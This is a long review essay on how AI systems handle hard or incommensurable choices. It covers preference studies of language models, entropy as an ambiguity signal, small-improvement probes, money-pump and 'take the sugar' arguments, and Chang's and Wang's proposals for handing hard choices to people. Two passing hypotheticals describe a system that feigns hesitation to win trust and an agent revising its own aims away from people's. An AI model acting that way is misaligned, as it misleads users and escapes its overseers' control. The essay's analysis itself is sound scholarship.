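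One difference between the studies is how much the researchers average before they look for a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders of presentation, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. Wasson and colleagues keep the orders apart, so the same model appears to have two opposite rankings. Pooling is better for finding out which outcomes a model tends to favour overall, but worse for finding out what it will answer when a user asks once.

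The teams also judge fit differently. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it identifies the option that the model chose more often. Their varied list of 500 outcomes probably produces many lopsided comparisons, such as a parrot against a war. These are a poor test of a scale, just as the doctor's lie about the tumour was a poor test of any particular weights. Wasson and colleagues roughly matched their stories for severity, which makes close cases more common, and a single scale is most likely to fail in close cases.

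Chawla and colleagues' test is stricter, but it doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. The test assumes the same noise for every option, and a Thurstone model with different variances can break the condition on win rates, as it does when it fits the first three careers. To settle this, someone would have to fit both kinds of model to the same choices, including improved versions of both options in a pair. Even if the single scale fit clearly better, completeness would remain untested, because none of these experiments let a language model answer that neither option was better.

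## Telling incommensurability from ties and uncertainty

Experiments that accept only "A" or "B" leave no way to answer that neither option is better. If a system reports its scores, a designer could treat cases where support and opposition are almost equal as hard and pass them to a person. Such scores can warn that people are likely to disagree, but it is less clear that they can identify incommensurable options, because exact ties and missing facts also produce nearly equal scores.

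### Entropy as a warning sign

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

The sum is over the possible answers, and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability. It is highest when all answers are equally likely, at about 0.69 for two answers and 1.10 for three.

Kaleido's formula gives totals for support, opposition and "either", and dividing each by their sum turns them into proportions. For the invented white lie, the proportions are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, so the entropy is 0.86.

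*Value Kaleidoscope* tested the hypothesis that entropy is high where people's decisions vary, using two collections. MoralChoice contains 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity moral scenarios. In Social Chemistry, crowdworkers had estimated what share of people would agree with a judgment about an action. The paper counted a judgment as uncontroversial if the estimate was at least 99% and as controversial if it was 50% or less.

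| Dataset | Entropy cutoff | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | 0.42 | 81% | 0.81 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.74 | 70% | 0.68 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag with the share of deserving cases that got one, and a perfect score is 1. The results are good for a model not trained to predict ambiguity. However, the Social Chemistry test left out the judgments between the two extremes, which are probably the hardest to sort. The team also chose each cutoff to maximise the F1 score, and the two cutoffs are far apart. An entropy of 0.6 would trigger a warning under one but not the other, so a designer would need human labels to set the cutoff for a new kind of case.

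Entropy can also be high when there is hardly any conflict. In Kaleido's scores for biking to work, support outweighed opposition by about seven to one, but the "either" total was also substantial. The same calculation gives an entropy of 0.82, almost as high as for the white lie.

Other researchers calculate entropy from a language model's own answers. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) did this for 32 models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment and compared high entropy to human hesitation. Confidence varied widely between models, even among large ones. The paper also notes that when a model is unsure, its answer can depend on the method used to draw it from the model's probabilities. Entropy is therefore worth measuring whatever its cause, because a user who sees only one answer cannot know that the next might be the opposite.

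### Three cases with the same entropy

Suppose a system like Kaleido gives these three actions identical totals:

| Action | Supports | Opposes | Either | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying a friend with two £5 notes instead of a £10 note | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Leaving one's mother to join the Free French | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Letting in a stranger who says he has lost his key to the building | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

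The first case is a trivial tie, and adding a pound to either side would settle it. The second is Sartre's example, which many philosophers regard as a choice between incommensurable options. A slightly better chance of reaching England would not settle it. In the third, the system doesn't know whether the man lives there. If he does, letting him in is kind, and if he is a burglar, it is a bad mistake. One call to the building's manager would probably answer that.

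Entropy depends only on the three proportions, so it is the same in every row, as is anything else calculated from them, such as the gap between support and opposition. More accurate probabilities would not help, because people's verdicts might really be evenly split in all three cases.

A user who reads the list of considerations could tell the cases apart, since "convenience" and "duty to care for one's mother" are very different entries. Adding a score for how much is at stake would separate the banknotes from the other two actions, but it would not identify incommensurability. If two patients are alike in every relevant respect and there is one kidney, the stakes are high and the options are exactly tied. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes the choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona as incommensurable but low-stakes, and says that picking arbitrarily is entirely appropriate.

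### Wang's identification argument

Kangyu Wang, who wrote that paper, rejects entropy as a test of hard choices because uncertainty and equality also spread the probabilities out. Wang traces the difficulty to AI agents being designed as optimisers, which look for the best option given their objectives. Humans can often tell incommensurable options from equal ones and from options they clearly prefer. Wang calls current agents' inability to do this the Identification Problem.

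Neither of the two basic ways of optimising for several objectives can identify incommensurable options. A single reward function can only rank two options or score them as equal. Pareto comparison leaves options that may be incommensurable, equally good or clearly ranked, without showing which. Applying a reward function to those remaining options doesn't help, because the Pareto step doesn't supply that information and the reward function still ranks them or scores them as equal.

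This is convincing for systems such as the planner of a self-driving car, but it doesn't show that no machine could make the distinction. Wang's proposed ensemble of reward models gives different outputs for an exact tie and for a disagreement between models. However, the models might disagree either because no single weighting is correct or because nobody knows which one is. The outputs would look the same in both cases, and one could distinguish them only by knowing why the designer included those weightings.

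#### Three harms

Wang argues that the Identification Problem leads to three harms. The first is the "blockage problem". If human values leave some choices hard, developers cannot fully align an agent with them when it treats every choice as having a best answer or a tie. A few moral theories would avoid this, such as pure utilitarianism or a strict ranking of principles like John Rawls's, but they are not popular in alignment research.

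The "untrustworthiness problem" concerns how people see such agents. If Sartre's pupil had easily formed a preference, Wang suggests, we would think something was wrong with him and hesitate to trust him with important decisions. We might suspect the same of a system that never finds a choice hard. This seems the weakest of the three problems, because a system could remove the suspicion by appearing to hesitate, without making better decisions.

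Wang's third harm, the "unreliability problem", arises from training on human choices, because a choice made without a preference doesn't reveal the person's values. Researchers could offer people "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equally good". Wang doubts that this would work at scale, since respondents would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and from uncertainty. Experts might be able to, but a small group of them would not represent the public. Researchers could avoid part of this difficulty by slightly improving one option and asking people to choose again, which people can do without understanding incommensurability.

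Wang concedes that older software never made the distinction either. People have long let ordinary algorithms choose for them without complaint, so it would be a double standard to hold the difference itself against AI. But Wang argues that the problem matters more with AI agents, because developers often design them to be more general and people supervise them less directly. Wang does not want agents to hand every hard choice back to a person, since a car that did so in traffic would be dangerous. The harms deserve the most attention where an agent chooses rarely and has time.

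Wang thinks the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models, because a chatbot recommending Lisbon is predicting text in the role of a decision-maker rather than weighing objectives of its own. But Wang also finds that studies treating language models as decision-makers have not shown that the models can identify incommensurable options. Researchers studying moral dilemmas, for example, typically look for conflicting principles, and principles can conflict even when the options are equally good.

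### Gaps in stated preferences

Testing whether a model can report that a question has no answer is easier when logic determines which questions those are. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026) gave models lists of a person's preferences and asked questions that sometimes could not be answered from the lists. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B.

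One kind of question compared bundles of items. Suppose someone likes pizza best, then sushi, then burgers, then tiramisu. They should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and tiramisu, because they like pizza more than sushi and burgers more than tiramisu. But the ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have pizza and tiramisu or sushi and burgers, because it doesn't show how much more they like pizza than sushi, or burgers than tiramisu.

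The models almost always answered even when the list did not settle the question. For every model and every type of list, at least 80% of the responses, and often all of them, chose the bundle with the best single item. The models did so even when that bundle contained only one item and the other contained more than 20. When the list did settle the question, they were right nearly every time.

A person might really choose this way, but nothing in the lists showed it. Hosseini and colleagues found that the models stated the rule as an assumption in no more than 17% of responses. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the same rule into their programs. The lists left a trade-off open, as human values do for Kaleido, and in both cases the system filled it in without being asked.

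#### Offering a way out

The other test used statements such as "x is preferred to y" about 100 items. A chain of these statements connected some pairs of items, so the person's preference between them could be inferred, but other pairs had no such chain. Hosseini and colleagues asked about both kinds of pair, first as an open question and then as a multiple-choice question that included the answer "there is not enough information to decide". The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 150 statements and, for connected pairs, a chain length of nine.

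| Model | Unconnected pair, open question | Unconnected pair, multiple choice | Connected pair, open question | Connected pair, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 100 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 100 | 17 | 10 |

Only Gemini benefited from the extra answer without any drawback. Claude never reported a gap when the question was open. With the extra answer available, it reported every real gap but also got two-thirds of the answerable questions wrong. A system can do well in the first two columns by reporting a gap almost everywhere. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS have excellent results there, but they often stopped searching too early and declared connected items incomparable too.

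In a further test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS were also more likely to correctly report that they could not answer when an item was missing from the list than when only the comparison was missing. They did so in 33% to 53% of questions of the first kind and at most 2% of the second. A choice between incommensurable values is more like the second kind, since nothing is missing from the description of the options.

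But these gaps were in the stated preferences, not in anyone's values. The person with the four dishes may know exactly which bundle they want, and a single question would reveal it. This is the same kind of case as the earlier one of the stranger who has lost his key. The results show that models can fill a gap without saying so, even when logic is enough to find it. They don't show directly what models do when every preference and fact is known and neither option is better.

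### The small-improvement test as a probe

The small-improvement argument suggests a more direct experiment. Let A and B be two options that a model chooses about equally often. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Write A+, which is A with a slight improvement, and a control version of A that changes the wording but improves nothing.
2. Check that the model reliably prefers A+ to A and has no clear preference between A and the control.
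3. Compare A+ and the control with B.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with the improvement on B's side.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A+ beats B about as reliably as it beats A, and B+ beats A in the same way | The model was treating A and B as a tie |
| Neither improvement changes the choices much | A and B are not an exact tie. They may be incommensurable for the model, or it may lack facts |
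| Only A+ gains a clear lead | A was already close to winning |
| A+ does worse against B than A did | The model has no stable order, or it reads the improvement differently from the researchers |

Researchers would also have to vary the size of the improvement. A large enough raise can settle even Raz's choice between law and music, so a raise that settles the choice is evidence of a tie only if it is very small.

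The small-improvement test is pointless for a system that chooses by comparing total scores, because any improvement to one option breaks a tie. It is informative only for systems whose choices don't come from a single total, which may include language models.

The second result in the table could reflect incommensurability or ignorance. Adding a sweet to one of two large jars also wouldn't change people's guesses about which holds more, although one does. Researchers could therefore also supply the missing facts. If the model learns that the stranger lives in the building, its answer should become clear. But Wang thinks Sartre's pupil would still face a hard choice even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute in England and how unhappy his mother would be.

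If a choice remains unsettled after one option is slightly improved and the relevant facts are known, an exact tie and ordinary ignorance are both unlikely. The remaining explanations are incommensurability, vagueness about which option is better, or a correct weighting that nobody can discover. Wang holds that choices alone can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. Testing a choice in this way could rule out equality, but it could not rule out an undiscoverable correct weighting.

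#### Controlling the noise

A small improvement has a small effect, which chance, among other things, could hide or imitate. If a model answers each question 100 times and picks A about half the time, the share of A answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 7. A real shift of 5 points would be hard to tell from chance. With 1,000 answers per question, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points.

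Averaging over both orders of the options can also mislead, because it makes a model that always picks the first option look perfectly balanced. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that Claude Opus's choices on a set of aesthetic questions came out almost even, but concludes that its data can't show whether the model was indifferent or habitually picked one position. The probe should start only with pairs on which choices are evenly balanced within each order.

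The same paper shows why the reworded control matters. When eight models got 18 dilemmas in English instead of Korean, their choice rates moved by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six verdicts flipped. Translation changes more than rewording does, but even a slight improvement to an option changes its wording. If the control moves the choices as much as A+ does, the experiment has measured only sensitivity to wording.

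*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios and found that adding a third option could change how models compared the first two, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The probe should therefore offer only two options at a time. All but one of the open-weight models also favoured the first option listed to some degree. Most models scored almost perfectly on "completeness", but that score reflected how much of a model's probability went to the listed options, and a model can always pick one of them without ranking them.

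To judge whether the remaining pattern is more than noise, researchers could fit two models to the choices, one with a tie and one without, and compare how well the data support each. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) used a method of this kind, Bayesian model selection, on ten versions of Llama 2 and 3, whose choices generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

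#### Who has run it

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment on a language model. Ajayi and colleagues came closest by testing improved and worsened versions of outcomes, but they did not start from evenly balanced pairs. They also counted any drop in an outcome's win rate as incoherence, whereas the probe tests whether choices stay balanced after an improvement.

Messerli and Reuter tested people on hard cases. They found violations of transitivity, and also that participants did not regard the options in some of the cases as incomparable. Messerli and Reuter thought rough equality or parity fitted the results better. No similar results exist for language models, so it is unknown whether a model's balanced choices would respond to a small improvement as people's do.

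### Whether saying "this is a hard choice" is enough

A chatbot that writes that a choice is hard may not have recognized the options as incommensurable. Wang agrees that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but thinks this is unlikely in practice because the data rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. In Wang's view, even an accurate predictor would only reproduce common human reactions, which is different from thinking about how the objectives bear on the options.

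For someone who wants a warning, whether the model understands why a choice is hard matters less than whether it calls choices hard only when they are, and not when they are easy, tied or uncertain only because facts are missing.

The best evidence on this comes from kidney allocation. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) described pairs of patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and let people and language models choose a patient or flip a coin. People chose the coin flip in many kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more than the other models, did so far less often than people.

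The team then replaced the coin with other answers that happen to resemble the distinctions at issue here. "Both patients are too similar" suggests a tie, and "I need more information" suggests missing facts. Two others were that both patients deserve the kidney and that neither does. The models seldom chose any of these, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No answer described two patients with strong claims of different kinds that don't balance, so the experiment could not detect a model that recognised incommensurability.

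Next, the team trained four open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the models had used the coin before training. Afterwards they used it often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient. They also chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. This is a harsh comparison, because two people can react differently to the same pair of patients, and no model could predict every individual's decision. Still, the models had not learned when people are undecided.

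Better tests of this kind need cases with known answers. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collects 345 high-stakes dilemmas with 3,795 perspectives from people with different values, partly to study whether models recognize when someone is ambivalent about a decision. Ambivalence is broader than incommensurability, since a person can also be torn between two equally good options or unsure of the facts.

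The small-improvement test can check a model's statements as well as its choices. Suppose a chatbot says that lying to the friend about the wedding speech and gently telling the truth are too different for either to be better. The user then adds that the friend is slightly more sensitive than expected, so the truth would spoil ten more minutes of the evening. If the chatbot now says the lie is clearly better, it has been treating the choice as a tie. If it gives the same answer as before, and also gives clear verdicts when one side is much stronger, its statement that the choice is hard deserves more weight.

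## Choosing when no option is best

A chatbot may correctly report that neither lying about the wedding speech nor gently telling the truth is better, but the guest still has to answer the friend. The friend would take silence as an answer too, perhaps a worse one. People and machines that face incommensurable options therefore need a way to choose that doesn't depend on finding the best one.

### Options that nothing beats

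The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a justified choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls optimization and maximization. Optimization requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every other, while maximization requires only that no other option be better. The two standards agree if completeness holds, because an option is then at least as good as any option that isn't better than it.

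Optimization and maximization give different results in Raz's career example. Suppose someone can choose the legal career, the higher-paid legal career or the musical career. The higher-paid legal career is better than the original one, but neither it nor the musical career is at least as good as the other. Optimization therefore justifies no choice. Maximization rules out the original legal career and allows the other two. It always allows at least one option, provided that the list of options is finite and the "better than" relation has no cycles.

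Raz accepts this result. He argues that if there are good reasons for each of two incommensurable options, those reasons justify choosing either. Chang disagrees where the options are incomparable. On her view, which she calls comparativism, a positive relation between the options makes a choice rational. Parity is such a relation, so it can justify a choice, but nothing justifies a choice between incomparable options, because no positive relation holds between them.

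Maximization also allows some options that never come first. In the earlier example, the weight on financial security ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the legal career scores 10 for security and 0 for fulfilment, while the musical career scores the reverse. Maximization would allow a career in music law that scores 4.8 on both, because neither of the others beats it at every weight. But at every weight one of the others scores at least 5, so music law never comes first. A designer could instead allow only options that come first at some acceptable weight. This stricter rule seems right if each weight stands for a complete and reasonable way of valuing the careers, because nobody who valued them in one of those ways would choose music law.

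### A chain of permissible swaps

Allowing any unbeaten option has a well-known danger. Suppose a woman turns down a legal career for a musical one. Later she is offered a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, and she may take it because it is still incommensurable with her musical career. If she is then offered a musical career slightly worse than her original one, she may take that too. Paying a small fee to get her original musical career back also seems justified, because it is better, but she would then be back where she began with less money.

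Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a shorter chain. The chooser swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for the slightly better B+, and then swaps B+ for A. Each repetition costs another ten cents. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many regard it as a sign of irrational preferences.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nien-hê Hsieh replies that the reasons for choosing a career also count against constant switching. Someone who keeps switching has in effect chosen neither career, which is worse than choosing either. A career also needs continued effort to succeed. And a person who takes one up may come to care more about what it offers, so the reasons for the alternative may no longer apply to her in the same way. This reply is convincing for careers and marriages, but less so for holiday bookings or shares,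 which lose nothing when someone exchanges them.

Broome's reply is more general. Someone who chooses law over music has also chosen it over any less attractive career in music. If such a career comes up later, she has already made that decision and should stick to it. She may still change her mind if she repudiates the earlier choice. She may then end up worse off than she could have been, but Broome doesn't think this is always irrational. Endorsing both decisions at once would be puzzling.

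Chang distinguishes two kinds of reason. Given reasons come from facts about the options, such as a job's salary, while will-based reasons are ones that people create by committing themselves. When two careers are on a par, the given reasons do not settle the choice, but someone who commits herself to music creates a reason to choose it, and that reason still counts when law comes up again. Commitment is optional, though, and someone who chooses music without it has no such reason to turn down the next swap.

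All three replies depend on the chooser remembering earlier choices. A chatbot that gives career advice in separate conversations, without a record of earlier ones, could recommend every step of the chain. A designer could prevent this by having the system list the options the user has turned down and avoid recommending anything worse than one of them. In the musician's case, this would block the first swap, since she had already turned down a better legal career. The rule would need an exception for people who have really changed their minds, as Broome allows.

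### Taking the sugar

Maximization applies directly when the chooser knows what each option will bring. Uncertain results raise a new problem, even in a single choice. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) starts from the familiar pattern of four items where A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but neither A nor A+ is ranked against B or B+. Hare's original puzzle uses two opaque boxes and a dollar, but it works the same way with careers.

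Suppose a fair coin toss determines which of two sealed envelopes contains a contract for the legal career (A) and which contains one for the musical career (B). The contract in one envelope, X, also comes with a small improvement, the "sugar", which is a higher salary for law or a few extra concerts for music. The chooser knows all this but not how the coin landed.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
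| Envelope X | A+ | B+ |
| Envelope Y | B | A |

If the coin landed heads, the choice is between A+ and B, and if it landed tails, the choice is between B+ and A. Neither career is better in either case, so the chooser can be certain that X does not contain a better career than Y.

Now compare expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. At a weight of 0.4 on financial security, A+ scores 4.2 and B+ scores 6.3, so X has an expected value of 5.25. A scores 4 and B scores 6, so Y has an expected value of 5. At 0.5 and 0.6 the individual scores change, but the averages are again 5.25 and 5. The same holds at every weight, and the reason does not depend on these numbers. For any scoring T,

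EV(X) − EV(Y) = ½ [T(A+) − T(A)] + ½ [T(B+) − T(B)],

and both brackets are positive on every scoring that ranks each improved career above the original.

Hare concludes that we should take the sugar, and so choose X. He argues that the chooser has a reason to prefer X, the improvement, and no reason to prefer Y. He also compares the puzzle with a case with a single envelope, which holds A or B depending on a coin toss and which the chooser can take with or without the improvement. Turning down the improvement would plainly be irrational. But taking the improved envelope gives a half chance of A+ and a half chance of B+, as X does, and taking the plain one gives the same chances as Y. If only the chances matter, X must be the right choice too. Hare's theory, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in the chooser's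 preferences, and Y never does.

#### Who rejects it

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, denies that taking the sugar is required. In her example, a donor must choose between a meals programme for homeless people and an arts programme in a poor school, which are on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. By driving east, the donor could also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Every way of valuing the outcomes gives driving east the higher expected value. But the donor knows that driving east will not produce a better outcome than driving west, because a lift is too small a benefit to settle the choice between the programmes.

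Schoenfield's principle is that if you are certain that neither of two options will produce more value than the other, you are not required to choose either. She argues that expected value matters only as a guide to value, so requiring the option with higher expected value here is an "expected-value fetish". She suggests that people feel drawn to the lift because in ordinary cases they can't rule out that the two outcomes are equally good, in which case the lift might make the difference. She thinks explaining hard choices by vagueness would not remove the problem, because it would still be odd if the donor were definitely required to drive east while knowing that neither outcome was definitely better.

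Bales and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than any alternative's. Taking envelope Y meets this condition. In the single-envelope case, leaving the improvement does not, because it gives a worse result whether the coin lands heads or tails. They conclude that the two cases differ even though the chances are identical.

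They also object that Hare's conclusion is fragile. Suppose the contents depend on a die roll instead, so that X has a one in six chance of containing law and a five in six chance of containing music. At a weight of 0.4 on security, X now has an expected value of 5.95 and Y 4.33. At 0.6, X has 4.55 and Y 5.67. Prospectism therefore permits either envelope, although the improvement is still in X. Hare could answer that X is now mostly a chance of music and Y mostly a chance of law, so the choice between them is partly a choice between careers. This is a good answer, but it means that the improvement decides the choice only when the odds are close to even.

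#### Replies on Hare's side

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend taking the sugar. They reject the idea that we may always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with full information. Suppose one ticket gives A+ if a coin lands heads and A if it lands tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Anyone who knew how the coin had landed would prefer one of the tickets, but before the toss the only sensible attitude is indifference.

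They also dispute that caring about outcomes supports Schoenfield. Suppose a job offers a $160,000 salary and 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss gives $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the fixed package is better in both respects. Someone could reasonably prefer the fixed package to the toss without preferring it to either package the toss might produce. On this view, a choice should be judged by how well it does on the considerations that make outcomes good. In the envelope case, X and Y offer the same chances of fulfilment and of financial security, except for the improvement, which favours X. Francis and Gustafsson turn Schoenfield's charge back on her side, accusing it of an "overall-ranking fetish".

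Their main argument uses a third envelope, which contains A on heads and B on tails. X is better than this envelope however the coin lands, since A+ beats A and B+ beats B. The third envelope differs from Y only in which career goes with which side of the coin, and that shouldn't matter. So X is better than Y. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to hold that it can matter whether heads means law or music, which is hard to believe when the coin is fair.

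A stronger version of Competitiveness would require us to choose an action that is never worse and sometimes better. Bales and colleagues find it attractive, but Francis and Gustafsson show that it leads to a circle of preferences among these three gambles, where each state has a one in three chance:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | B | A |
| 2 | A | A+ | B |
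| 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 in the first state and is not worse in the others. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. The philosopher Brian Hedden finds a similar circle in versions of the Pareto principle that use "not worse" in place of "at least as good", and argues that some influential arguments about uncertainty and parity fail because they rely on these versions. The weaker Competitiveness principle avoids this problem because it permits choices but never requires them.

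Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and every position has a drawback. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents several plausible constraints that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy all at once.

Repetition strengthens the case for X, which matters for a system that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times. Suppose a careers service opens one such pair of envelopes for each of 1,000 people and we can add up the results. At a weight of 0.4, always choosing X gives a total about 250 points higher than always choosing Y, and chance would typically move that difference by only about 65 points. X comes out ahead at every acceptable weight unless heads and tails differ by more than about 120 in the 1,000 tosses, which almost never happens. A system that used several weightings should therefore calculate expected values first and then check whether the weightings agree.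 If it checked each possible result separately, it would treat X and Y as equally acceptable every time.

### Committing instead of flipping a coin

Neither of Sen's standards explains how to choose between two unbeaten options. Many people would flip a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang thinks that this is never intrinsically permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options relate to each other, when they are on a par. She allows that someone might flip a coin for another reason, such as saving time. She thinks arbitrary selection is always intrinsically permissible if the options are incomparable, if it is indeterminate which is better, or if the choice is "shot through with uncertainty".

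Chang's claim about uncertainty is too broad. Schoenfield recalls Frank Jackson's example of a sick child and three pills. The first pill will cure the child but probably cause a mild headache. One of the other two will cure the child with no side effects and the other will kill the child, but nobody knows which is which. The first pill is obviously the right choice despite the uncertainty. Chang's claim is more plausible if she means only cases in which the available information favours neither option.

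On Chang's account, people settle hard choices by committing themselves. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's example of a person who could marry Harry, Tom or Dick, all of whom are on a par. By committing to Harry, the person makes him the best one to spend a life with. If the person instead drifts into life with Harry, choosing him intentionally but without commitment, he remains on a par with the other two. Chang thinks such commitments help determine people's later values and are central to human agency.

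In a 2026 *Cherwell* interview, Ruth Chang explained why it matters who chooses. Well-meaning parents may want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person and move to a particular city. None of these need be a bad choice, and if the options are on a par, it would not be irrational for the child to accept them all. But a child who always did so would become the person the parents wanted. Chang thinks the same would happen to people who let AI systems settle their hard choices.

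This explains how either career can be permissible while a coin flip is not, since her complaint is about how the person chooses. The account is persuasive for careers and marriages, but less so for desserts or holiday destinations, where people lose little by drifting. It also fits less well when someone chooses on behalf of others. In the kidney experiments described earlier, people often preferred a coin flip to choosing a patient. An official who "committed" to one patient would create a reason that the other patient had no cause to accept, whereas a lottery at least gives both the same chance.

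#### Bringing in a person

Developers already put a "human in the loop" in several ways, for example by having someone approve a weapon's use or set the weights in a program. Chang's account leads her to propose another, in which a system recognises when two options are on a par and hands the choice to a person, whose commitment then becomes an input. A machine could instead predict what the person would commit to. Cheng reports Chang's reply that a machine may well be able to do this, but that without an actual commitment the person's values and the machine's will diverge.

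The proposal works only if the system can detect hard choices, and no current method does this reliably. Chang acknowledges in the interview that redesigning systems to do so will be expensive, but considers it necessary. She thinks that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that doing so on a large scale amounts to misalignment.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion from Ruth Chang's theory. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that turns everything a designer cares about into one number for the system to raise or lower. Options that are on a par can't be represented this way, so Goodman concludes that there are choices that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". He applies this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine that starts out uncertain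 about human values and learns them by watching what people choose. Goodman argues that if people partly create their reasons in the act of choosing, a machine can't learn those reasons from their earlier behaviour.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and should be fair to men and women. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who apply would do the job well. An algorithm that recommends exactly those 100 people gives every suitable candidate the same chance, but men are more likely than women to be recommended. If it recommended 50 of each, men and women would be equally likely to be recommended, but it would pass over at least ten suitable men and include at least ten unsuitable women. He cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three common conditions for fairness cannot, in general, all be met at once. He concludes that certain conceptions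 of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit themselves to one.

The definitions do conflict, but that does not show that they are on a par. One of them could still be the better definition for hiring, just as honesty and kindness can conflict even when one clearly outweighs the other. The limit is also narrower than Goodman's title suggests. He accepts that an AI system can apply a definition once people have committed to it. And although one objective function cannot represent parity, a set of them can. The only part of the hard limit left is the claim that a machine cannot make the commitment itself.

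#### Why robots cannot commit

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, agree that a machine cannot create reasons as people do. People can create reasons by making promises, signing contracts or adopting policies, because others recognise their authority to do so. A robot can end up doing one thing rather than another, but it lacks this authority, which philosophers call a normative power.

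They also doubt that the designers could commit on the robot's behalf. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a quiet route and a fast one, which are on a par. If the designers programmed it always to take the quiet route, its settings would rank that route first, and the robot would not recognise a hard choice. Their decision also might not cover what to do if the fast route became slightly faster the next day. It is also unclear whether designers have the standing to decide. Even someone who can predict a committee's decision cannot make it before the committee meets. Settings chosen by the user have similar gaps. The robot could phone the user whenever it got stuck, but that would make it less autonomous.

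Laitinen and Sahlgren end by suggesting a simpler solution, which they think deserves a closer look. The robot could treat both routes as good enough and flip a coin. For parcels this seems right. It also makes the task easier, since the robot needs only to recognise that neither route is better. They still expect this to be difficult, because parity is not transitive. To learn to recognise parity, a system would need training data about pairs of options, not just a value for each option.

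### Asking, picking or revising the aims

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang distinguishes picking an option from resolving a hard choice. To resolve it, the chooser must form a preference where they had none, through deliberation and without learning new facts. If Sartre's pupil had thought his choice through and come to prefer joining the Free French in England, he would have changed his priorities and in a sense remade himself. If he had gone because of a coin flip, what he cared about would have stayed the same.

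Wang argues that no current AI agent can do what the pupil could have done, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Some systems modify their own reward models, but within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang supports the claim with expert opinion, not a proof, and accepts that future agents may be different. An agent that recognised a hard choice could therefore respond in three ways, each with different advantages.

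| Response | Speed | Accountability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Slow, and often impossible in traffic or fast trading | The person answers for the choice | Keeps the system's aims fixed, but a sudden handover can be dangerous |
| Pick at random | Fast and cheap | Weakens the link between the system's aims and its choice | Keeps the aims fixed |
| Revise its own aims | Unknown, since no system can do it | The system might answer for the choice, if a machine ever can | Its aims may drift away from people's and become harder to trace |

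Asking a person is best when choices are rare, important and not urgent. Wang accepts this but objects to making it the general rule, because people often build agents so that they don't have to make the choices themselves. Someone who received 50 requests a day would probably start approving them without much thought, so asking them would add little.

Picking at random is better suited to frequent, minor choices. Wang worries that randomness breaks the causal chain between an agent's internal states and its actions, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. This matters only if an AI agent can be accountable, which Wang notes most philosophers doubt. Whoever decided to use a lottery can still answer for that decision and for the options it included. If a hospital draws lots between two patients, their relatives can reasonably ask why the hospital considered both patients eligible.

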